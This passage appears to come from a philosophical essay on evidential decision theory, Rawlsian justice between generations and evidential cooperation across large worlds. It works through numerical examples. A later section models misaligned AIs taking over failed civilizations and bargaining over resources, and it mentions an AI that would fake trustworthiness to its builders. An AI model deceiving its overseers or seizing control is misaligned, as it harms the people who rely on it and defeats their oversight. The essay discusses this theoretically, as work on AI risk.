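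Gustafsson and Mogensen respond to the objection that a veil should rule out any option that tells the parties who they are. They reply that the veil's purpose is to hide what distinguishes a person from others. If the parties choose not to save, everyone who ever lives belongs to the first generation, so knowing their generation doesn't distinguish them from anyone. Forbidding choices about who will exist doesn't help either, since decisions about saving predictably affect the size and membership of later generations.

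Some philosophers deny that there was ever a first generation, because our ancestors only gradually became the sort of beings to whom justice applies. Gustafsson and Mogensen reply that a boundary can exist even if it is vague. In any case, they want a theory of justice that could apply to a world with a clear beginning. They also consider a proposal that trustees choose on people's behalf. If a trustee can represent only someone who exists, and her choice doesn't determine whom she represents, she can work out that she represents a member of the first generation.

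### Choosing for the news

Gustafsson and Mogensen reject what they call the Causal View, an assumption behind the first step of the argument. On this view, the parties believe that agreeing to a principle causes it to govern their society. Gustafsson and Mogensen replace it with the Evidential View, on which the parties believe that their agreement is only evidence about which principles govern their society. They also assume that the parties follow EDT. The parties need to, because a causal decision theorist who thought that her choice had no effects would not care which principle she chose.

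The parties' choice is evidence about earlier generations because Rawls's theory describes a perfectly just society, in which everyone complies with the principles of justice. If the parties choose a principle that requires saving, they can conclude that earlier generations saved too and that they have inherited the results. So even parties who know they all belong to one generation, and who care only about themselves, have a reason to save. They have to weigh what they would give up by saving against the good news that their ancestors saved.

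This reasoning also avoids the difficulty with English's test. The parties already know that they exist, so nothing they learn about past saving can change their confidence in that. It therefore doesn't matter to them that they wouldn't have been born if their ancestors had saved differently.

In the case of the first generation, the parties no longer think that the second generation's existence depends causally on what they choose, so the argument fails at its first step. They might restate it in terms of evidence, saying that their choice is evidence about whether the second generation exists but not about whether they themselves exist, so they are not the second generation. Gustafsson and Mogensen point out that this is a fallacy. A man may be certain that his brother exists and unsure whether a masked stranger does, but it doesn't follow that the stranger isn't his brother.

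The parties should therefore ask what they would learn from each choice. If they choose not to save, they learn that there is only one generation and that each of them has 5. If they choose to save, they learn that there are two generations, but not which one they are in. With an even chance of being in either, they expect (1 + 13) / 2 = 7, so they choose to save.

Mogensen argues that bringing EDT into Rawls's theory is not ad hoc, because Rawls's followers already rely on it when they ignore the possibility that the parties will disagree. Suppose that two parties each choose principle P or principle Q. Each gets k if both choose P, k′ if both choose Q, and λ if they choose differently. Since they are in identical positions, each is certain that the other will choose as she does. If she follows EDT, she only has to compare k with k′. But if she follows causal decision theory, she needs a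 probability that the other will choose P, and this probability can't depend on her own choice. Say that k is 6, k′ is 5 and λ is 0, and that she thinks the other has a 20% chance of choosing P. Then she expects 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 from P and 0.8 × 5 = 4 from Q, so she chooses Q even though both of them would prefer to agree on P. Mogensen claims only that solving this problem in causal terms would need further assumptions.

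He also argues that the parties' choices could never have been causes. Rawls's principles are mainly about people's starting places in life, and adults can't change where they started. Rawls says that we can enter the original position at any time, just by reasoning under its restrictions, so the parties needn't be souls waiting to be born. An ordinary person who reasons this way can't affect the circumstances of her birth, though her choice of principle may be evidence about them.

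### Which principle would the parties choose?

Rawls doesn't apply the maximin rule to saving. The first generation is the worst off, and no amount of saving can help it, so he thinks the rule would require no saving. Gustafsson and Mogensen therefore assume that the parties maximize expected utility. Even then, the parties need to know how likely they are to belong to a generation that may never exist.

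This becomes a problem in the paper's second case, where the payoffs are as before but saving leads to a second generation only if a fair coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the first generation has 1 and there is nobody else. A party considering this option might be in any of three positions, and there are three ways to assign probabilities to them:

| What the party treats as equally likely | First generation, heads (1) | Second generation, heads (13) | First generation, tails (1) | Expected from saving |
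|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being in either generation | 25% | 50% | 25% | 7 |
| Being in any of the three positions | 33% | 33% | 33% | 5 |
| Heads or tails, then either generation that exists | 25% | 25% | 50% | 4 |

Not saving gives 5. Saving is therefore better by the first method, equally good by the second and worse by the third.

The second and third methods correspond to rival answers to the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty wakes once if a coin lands one way and twice if it lands the other, can't tell the wakings apart, and has to say how likely it is that she is in a two-waking experiment. In *Social Contract Theory and Future Generations*, Gustafsson (2019) reports being surprised that this kind of reasoning and the dispute over EDT are both so important for social contract theory.

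Gustafsson and Mogensen choose among the methods by asking what happens when people apply each one repeatedly. One of their cases involves two decisions. We can think of the first as a choice between settling now and waiting. If the parties wait, and an event with probability one half occurs, they must then decide whether there will be a second generation.

| Plan | If the event occurs | If it doesn't occur |
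|---|---|---|
| Settle now | First generation has 2 | First generation has 10 |
| Wait, and have no second generation | First generation has 3 | First generation has 11 |
| Wait, and have a second generation | First generation has 7, second has 1 | First generation has 11 |

Parties who use the first method would have a second generation at the second decision, because (7 + 1) / 2 = 4 is more than 3. They foresee this at the first decision. If they wait, the first generation can expect (7 + 11) / 2 = 9 and the second will have 1 if it exists, so the average is 5. If they settle, the first generation can expect (2 + 10) / 2 = 6, so they settle. But if they had waited and then had no second generation, exactly the same people would have existed and each would have been better off, whether or not the event occurred.

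The first method also gives someone who is extremely unlikely to exist as much weight as someone who is certain to exist. The second method avoids this, but Gustafsson and Mogensen show that, with different numbers, it leads to the same kind of mistake over two decisions.

Parties who use the third method give each outcome a fixed value, the average well-being of the people in it, and maximize the expected value. In the example, they expect (4 + 11) / 2 = 7.5 from waiting and 6 from settling, so they wait. They can't make the first group's mistake. A plan that gives the same people more in every state also has a higher average in every state. Since the values never change, the parties have no reason to abandon the plan halfway through. Armstrong's argument for fixing an exchange rate before the parties know which game they will play works the same way.

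Gustafsson and Mogensen conclude that the parties would choose this principle, known as ex post average utilitarianism. It doesn't always favour later generations. In the coin case, the parties would decide not to save. If the second generation had a probability p of existing, saving would be worth 7p + (1 − p), or 1 + 6p, which exceeds 5 only if p is above two-thirds.

The principle can also recommend an option that is worse for each generation, given that it exists. In another of the paper's cases, a safe choice gives the first generation 6 and the second 2, for an average of 4. A risky choice has two equally likely results: either both generations exist and have 1, or only the first exists and has 9. Under the risky choice, the first generation expects 5 and the second has 1 if it exists, so each does worse than under the safe one. The principle still recommends the risky choice, because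 its expected average is (1 + 9) / 2 = 5. Gustafsson and Mogensen reply that the parties don't know which generation they belong to, and that the risky choice is evidence that they are in the first. They have a 75% chance of being in it after the risky choice and a 50% chance after the safe one.

This reply won't work against an example in Gustafsson and Spears (2023), in *Ex-Post Average Utilitarianism Can Be Worse for All Affected*. Bob is certain to exist, while Ann exists only in the first of two equally likely states:

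| | Prospect A, first state | Prospect A, second state | Prospect B, first state | Prospect B, second state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | doesn't exist | 1 | doesn't exist |
| Bob | 1 | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 7 | 5 | 1 |

The choice makes no difference to Ann. Bob has an even chance of 9 or 1 under B and an even chance of 7 or 1 under A, so B is better for him. Yet the expected average is 4 under A and 3 under B, so the parties would choose A, against the interests of the only person the choice affects. The same people exist in each state under both prospects, so the choice gives no evidence about whether one is Ann or Bob.

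The parties choose A because in the first state they might be Ann, who would not benefit from Bob's good fortune, while in the second state they are sure to be Bob. If a party learned that she was Bob and treated this as evidence, as the third method implies, she would think the second state twice as likely as the first. She would expect 5 from A and about 3.7 from B, and so would still prefer A. But if Bob thinks his existence is not evidence about the state, he expects 4 from A and 5 from B. Whether the veil disadvantages him depends on whether he should treat being Bob as evidence, just as an A-agent's views about compromise can depend on whether she should treat her values as evidence of how common they are.

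Gustafsson and Mogensen accept that average utilitarianism conflicts with many people's moral judgments. They argue that these judgments wouldn't influence the parties, who care only about their own ends, but concede that the judgments may be good reasons to reject the whole contractualist approach.

### What carries over to ECL

In both cases, an agent can take her choice as evidence about what people she cannot influence did for her. The objection that earlier generations have already either saved or not is the same argument that causal decision theorists give for defecting in the donation game, and a follower of EDT can answer both in the same way.

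But EDT leads the first generation to save only if its members are also behind the veil. If they knew which generation they were, they would expect 1 from saving and 5 from consuming, and no evidence about anyone else could make up the difference. Gustafsson and Mogensen give the parties both EDT and the veil, whereas an agent who practises ECL from the updated standpoint has only EDT.

She also can't assume that others comply. The parties know that all generations follow whatever principle they choose, because the theory describes a perfectly just society. In ECL, she has to estimate how much evidence her choice gives her about what others do.

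The two theories can also include different people. Arrhenius and Andersson, in *Constructivist Contractualism and Future Generations*, argue that contractualists like Rawls must decide whom to count among the "we" who accept the principles and justify whom they leave out. In ECL, an agent's partners depend on whose decisions correlate with its own and on what each side can do for the other. An animal that can't reason about cooperation gets no weight of its own, however badly it suffers, and can benefit only if some of the cooperators care about it.

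It would also be strange for many agents in ECL to maximize the average. The parties in Gustafsson and Mogensen's theory want a high level of well-being for themselves, whoever they turn out to be, whereas someone who wants to reduce suffering cares about suffering even in worlds where she would never have lived.

### Two grounds for a veil

The most important difference is the veil's purpose. Contractualists use it to find fair principles. A judge might ask what people would have agreed to without knowing which side of a dispute they would be on, because she wants a verdict that favours neither side. She doesn't claim that the losing side will benefit from the verdict. Defenders of the updateless standpoint, by contrast, claim that an agent will serve her own ends best by following the policy she would once have chosen, whatever those ends are and even if she doesn't care about fairness.

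This affects what each side may put behind its veil. Rawls wrote that "we want to define the original position so that we get the desired solution". That is reasonable when looking for fair principles, since we can adjust the veil until its results fit our considered judgments about justice. But someone who wants to show that a selfish agent has reason to keep a bargain can't choose the agent's prior beliefs to get that result. If they need a veil that hides the agent's values, they have to explain why the agent should now be guided by what she would have wanted behind it.

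Suppose we could prove that everyone behind a fair veil would choose to save. A member of the first generation who knew her place could accept the proof and still consume everything. She would be acting unjustly, but the proof wouldn't show that she was wrong about how to get what she wants. We would need one of the arguments from precommitment to show that, and these give her little reason to honour a commitment she never had the chance to make.

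Gauthier tries to derive morality from instrumental rationality alone. He argues that people benefit from becoming the kind of person who keeps agreements, because others who can recognize a cheat won't cooperate with one, and that acting on this disposition is then rational. But his bargain is hypothetical too, so he also has to explain why a person should keep terms she never accepted. He lets the parties know who they are, but he still faces this problem, and his bargain gives Cal nothing.

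If an agent cares about fairness for its own sake, a fair veil gives her a reason to keep the terms of a compromise even after she learns that she loses by them. This reason doesn't depend on precommitment or correlation. If fairness requires her to help B-agents, it does so even if her choice gives her no evidence about what they will do for her.

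## Two cases in which the standpoint decides the outcome

Aligning an AI means getting it to pursue what its makers want. If a civilization builds advanced AI and fails to align it, an AI with other values may take over everything the civilization could have had. Nobody knows yet whether people on Earth will succeed, so they can still agree to terms without knowing whom those terms will favour.

This makes a kind of insurance possible. Civilizations that succeed would spend part of their resources on the values of the AIs that prevailed elsewhere, and those AIs would set aside some of theirs for the civilizations they defeated. But a civilization that has already succeeded has nothing left to insure against, so it may wonder why it should contribute. Something similar can happen with one person, who might have accepted a compromise between her moral views before she learned how large the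 universe is.

### Insurance against failing at alignment

Suppose that half of all civilizations succeed at alignment and half are defeated by their own AIs, and that the winner in each region controls one unit of resources. A civilization gets √r units of utility from r units of resources, so each additional bit of resources adds less utility than the last. The AIs want paperclips, and can make twice as many with twice the resources. Under the bargain, each successful civilization spends 2% of its resources on paperclips, and each victorious AI leaves 1% of its resources to the civilization it defeated.

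| | Civilization, if it succeeds | Civilization, if it fails | Civilization expects beforehand | Resources spent on paperclips, per success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bargain | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Bargain | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.545 | 1.01 |

Both sides gain. The civilizations benefit even though they give up twice what they receive, because a small share is worth a great deal to a civilization that would otherwise have nothing. If their utility also rose in proportion to resources, they would expect only ½ × 0.98 + ½ × 0.01 = 0.495 from the bargain, and would do better without it. A civilization that wants as much as possible of something good, and doesn't mind where it exists, can make it at home with the resources it would have given up.

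For this to work, the AIs must gain from sparing people, though they don't have to be kind. An AI that follows EDT won't spare anyone just because it accepts a theory that favours cooperating with its copies. If successful civilizations would compensate the AIs regardless of what the AIs did, the AIs would lose 1% by sparing people and gain nothing. An AI's decision to spare people must therefore be evidence that distant civilizations compensate AIs. By Finnveden's condition, with equal numbers on each side, the AI's correlation with those civilizations must be more than half as strong as its correlation with other AIs like itself. Agents this different may not be that strongly correlated.

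An AI's builders could try to bargain with it directly, by releasing it only if it would later share what it gained. For this to work, they would have to be able to tell whether it really would share. An AI that meant to cheat would try to look like one that meant to keep its word, and anyone who understood it well enough to tell the difference could probably have aligned it in the first place.

Successful civilizations also have to guess what the other AIs want. One may want paperclips and another gold obelisks. This variety isn't a problem in itself, because if there are a hundred equally common kinds of AI, each kind receives a hundredth of the resources but also makes only a hundredth of the sacrifices. Wrong guesses are more serious, because if half the resources go to things that no AI wants, the civilizations have to give twice as much for the same result.

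### After the result is known

Now suppose a civilization learns that it has succeeded. Cooperating would lower its utility by about 0.01 units. Whether it still has a reason to cooperate depends on what it cares about and on who else exists.

Learning that it succeeded makes little difference to a civilization if there are failed civilizations elsewhere and it cares about them as much as about itself. Each failed civilization gains 0.1 when an AI spares it something, and the successful civilization counts that as a gain. If its correlation with the AIs is half as strong as its correlation with other successful civilizations, and the same ratio holds for the AIs, then any transfer between 2% and about 9.7% suits both sides under ordinary ECL from the updated standpoint, where everyone already knows who won where.

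If the civilization cares only about its own people, it is in the same position as the first player on the donation ladder. Before learning the result, it expected to gain 0.045 from the bargain, and now it is certain to lose 0.01. It will keep its side of the bargain if it is updateless and refuse if it isn't. The same is true if it cares about failed civilizations but none exist, because then its only reason to keep the bargain is that it might have needed rescue itself.

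We can't tell from our uncertainty about alignment which of these cases we are in. Someone who thinks humanity has a 50% chance of success may believe that about half of all civilizations like ours succeed, or that humanity succeeds in half of the quantum branches leading from today. Or she may think that alignment is either easy for nearly everyone or hard for nearly everyone, without knowing which. The outcomes would then be correlated, like those of cake machines from a single factory.

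Suppose there is an even chance that alignment is easy and 90% of civilizations succeed, or that it is hard and only 10% do. If alignment is easy, there are nine successful civilizations for every AI. Each civilization gives 2% of a region's resources, so each AI receives 18% in return for giving up 1%. If alignment is hard, there are nine AIs for every successful civilization, and each AI receives a ninth of 2%, or about 0.2%, for the same 1%. AIs that know alignment is hard will therefore refuse, and the civilizations would lose their insurance in the world where they were most likely to need it.

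AIs that committed before learning which world was real would accept the original terms, because they would expect to receive 2% for each 1% they gave up. But the parties can also set new terms afterwards. In the hard world, the few successful civilizations could give up 10% each, which would give each AI 1.1%. Each successful civilization would lose about 0.05 units of utility, and each of nine failed civilizations would gain 0.1. If successful civilizations care about the others, and the correlations are strong enough, a bargain can still work after the discovery, even if no one is updateless.

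The fewer civilizations succeed, the less they can offer the AIs of those that fail. If only one civilization in a million succeeds, it can compensate each AI for at most about a millionth of that AI's resources, even if it gives up everything. For an AI that controlled a galaxy of 100 billion stars, a millionth would still be 100,000 stars, which might be plenty for the people who used to live there. But if every civilization fails, none can compensate the AIs, and an AI would spare people only if it were updateless and honoured a bargain with civilizations that might have succeeded.

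### Does anyone need to commit beforehand?

Nguyen raises this question about a slightly different arrangement in a comment under *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*. Humanity might cooperate with other civilizations that have not yet built superintelligent AI. If we then succeeded at alignment and they failed, we would spend some of our resources on what they had valued. The arrangement requires nothing from the AIs that defeated them. It can't save anyone's life, but it can promote whatever the failed civilizations wanted for the wider universe.

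Nguyen is unsure whether people would have to commit to sharing now, before they know the result. Updatelessness might make that unnecessary, since a civilization that succeeded could see afterward that sharing had been the right policy and follow it then.

That works only if the civilization is updateless by then. If it isn't, it may still share because it cares about the others, or because sharing is evidence that civilizations with different values are promoting its own. It needs to commit in advance only if it will have none of these reasons to share.

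In that case, it still has time to make one. Armstrong's objection that the insurance comes too late doesn't apply here, because people who know their values do not yet know whether their civilization will succeed. They can use only their present beliefs to judge the bargain, and find that it is worth 0.545 to them instead of 0.5. An AI could be in a similar position during training, if it already had its own values but did not know whether it would ever be in control. Neither the people nor the AI would have to imagine a time before they had values.

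It is less clear how people today could bind whoever later controls an aligned AI. Nguyen and Aldred suggest working to make future AI systems, aligned or not, engage in ECL. Humanity would then join the civilizations that try to cooperate. Not all of them will succeed, but to a first approximation they all benefit from those that do. Nguyen and Aldred add that the effort has to be genuine, because a civilization that makes only a token effort gets evidence that others are doing the same.

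Nguyen also suggests we might be able to make a misaligned AI more likely to have values with diminishing returns. In the numerical example, we would then have to give up much less for the insurance. If the AI also got √r units of utility from r units of resources in each region, the two sides could exchange 1% for 1%. Each would then expect ½ × √0.99 + ½ × √0.01, or about 0.547, instead of 0.5. Nguyen acknowledges that this depends on having some influence over AIs we don't fully control.

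In emails that Nguyen and Aldred quote, Christiano guessed that working out what ECL recommends and building a suitable AI might be 20% as good as building an aligned AI, but he saw a reasonable chance that the true figure is close to zero or to 100%. He later said that 20% seemed too low.

Under a more radical proposal, a civilization would hand over its whole world to another species. Suppose trying to align an AI carries a 10% risk of extinction. A civilization could instead simulate the evolution of another intelligent species, check that this species would have made the same offer in its place, and give it control. If every such civilization did this, they would all in effect exchange worlds, and none would run the 10% risk.

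Someone who didn't know which side of the exchange she was on might well agree to it. But a civilization that knows it is doing the simulating gives up a 90% chance of keeping its own world. To agree from this updated standpoint, it needs evidence that distant civilizations are giving worlds to people with its values, or reason to think that it might itself be in a simulation and under test. It also has to predict how an alien society would behave in a situation it can't fully reproduce, which could be as hard as alignment.

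### A bargain between one person's moral views

Wei Dai (2014) considers bargains between one person's moral views in the post *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?* Astronomical waste is the value lost if the resources of a vast universe are never put to good use. It matters enormously to total utilitarians, who want to maximize total well-being. But many people only partly believe in total utilitarianism and give some credence to views on which the size of the universe matters much less.

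A person who finds several moral views plausible can act on them all by imagining a parliament. Each view gets seats in proportion to how plausible she finds it, and she does what the delegates would agree on. Delegates who care about different things can trade votes, including votes in universes that may turn out not to be real.

Suppose that Nadia divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism and a view on which what matters is that she treats the people around her well. She doesn't yet know whether the universe is large or small, and gives each an even chance. For total utilitarianism, full control over her life would be worth 1,000 units in a large universe and 1 unit in a small one. For the duty view, it would be worth 1 unit in either. The two views could agree to the following bargain:

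| | Total utilitarianism's share of influence, large universe | Its share, small universe | Total utilitarianism expects | The duty view expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bargain | 50% | 50% | 250.25 | 0.5 |
| Bargain | 70% | 0% | 350 | 0.65 |

Both views gain, because each has more influence in the case where influence matters most according to that view. In exchange, the duty view's share of influence drops from half to 30% if the universe turns out to be large, and total utilitarianism's share drops to zero if it turns out to be small.

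Cosmologists' estimates suggest that our universe can support only a finite amount of computation, perhaps around 10^120 operations, which is far less than an unlimited universe would allow. A later post, *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, restates the argument that a total utilitarian should once have been willing to trade influence in this universe for influence in universes with far more resources, and that it may therefore be rational to act as if the trade had happened. Nadia would then stop worrying about astronomical waste, though she finds total utilitarianism as plausible as before.

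The post grants that a total utilitarian may not accept this, and then considers possible sources of value beyond our universe. Nadia's total utilitarian delegates can object that nobody made the bargain. In a small universe, honouring it leaves them with 0 instead of 0.5. As in counterfactual mugging, they are being asked to give something up for a prize they already know they haven't won.

Their answer should change if the larger universes are real and contain people like Nadia. If her decision is evidence about what those people decide, total utilitarian value falls by 0.5 units here and rises by 200 for each such person in a large universe. A total utilitarian who cares about those universes has reason to accept this trade even without being updateless.

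### Is the bargain a good model of moral uncertainty?

Trades in a moral parliament can require people to abandon a concern that they still feel, which is a possible objection to the whole idea. But if Nadia forbids all such trades before she knows how large the universe is, she chooses a plan that is worse, by both of her moral views, than another she could have chosen. Any method of handling moral uncertainty that rules out trading is likely to have this problem in some cases.

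It is also unclear when the parliament should meet. If it meets separately for each decision, the delegates can't exchange votes now for votes later, so they miss trades that all of them would welcome. If it settles a plan for Nadia's whole life at once, the delegates can make those trades, but the plan then has to specify what happens to the seats for every way in which her credences about ethics might change.

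Another objection is that people may be unable to keep the other side of the bargain. Nadia might already be doing as much for the distant future as she can bear. If she learned that the universe was large, she might try to do more, exhaust herself and achieve less. There would then be no total utilitarian reason to give up the theory's influence in a small universe.

With stakes as unequal as in the example, though, raising its influence in the large universe from 50% to just over 50.05% would make up for losing all its influence in the small one. The objection succeeds only if she could do practically nothing more.

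Nadia may not need an earlier bargain between her two views, because she can act on what she now knows. If she discovers that the universe is small, projects for the distant future will look less valuable, so she may spend more of her effort on the people around her. Suppose she compares her two views at a fixed rate, counting one unit for the duty view as μ units for total utilitarianism. For any μ between 1 and 1,000, she gives all her effort to total utilitarianism in a large universe and all of it to the duty view in a small one.

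The standpoints therefore conflict only if she gives each view a fixed share of influence in whatever universe she finds herself. Doing so is like resetting the weights after learning which flavour the cake machine makes. A fixed exchange rate between the views avoids the waste, as Armstrong's argument about unknown games shows, but she has to find one. People often turn to a parliament because they don't know how to compare their moral views on one scale.

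The terms must also specify when the question of the universe's size counts as settled. If Nadia still gives a 1% probability to the large universe, full influence over her life is worth 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 1, or about 11 units, to total utilitarianism. Over 90% of that comes from the large-universe case, so total utilitarianism's delegates could reasonably insist that the question is still open. Any non-zero probability that the universe is infinite seems to make the expected stakes infinite too, and expected values may then be no use in deciding what to trade.

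This kind of uncertainty also leaves room for bargains between Nadia's views. These can cover facts she hasn't yet learned and be judged by her current odds. At a 1% probability of a large universe, having half the influence in both cases gives total utilitarianism an expected value of about 5.5 units, compared with 7 under the 70% bargain. For the duty view, the bargain raises the expected value from 0.5 to about 0.99. An updated Nadia could therefore adopt the bargain today, as long as she had some way of keeping to it once she knew the size of the universe.
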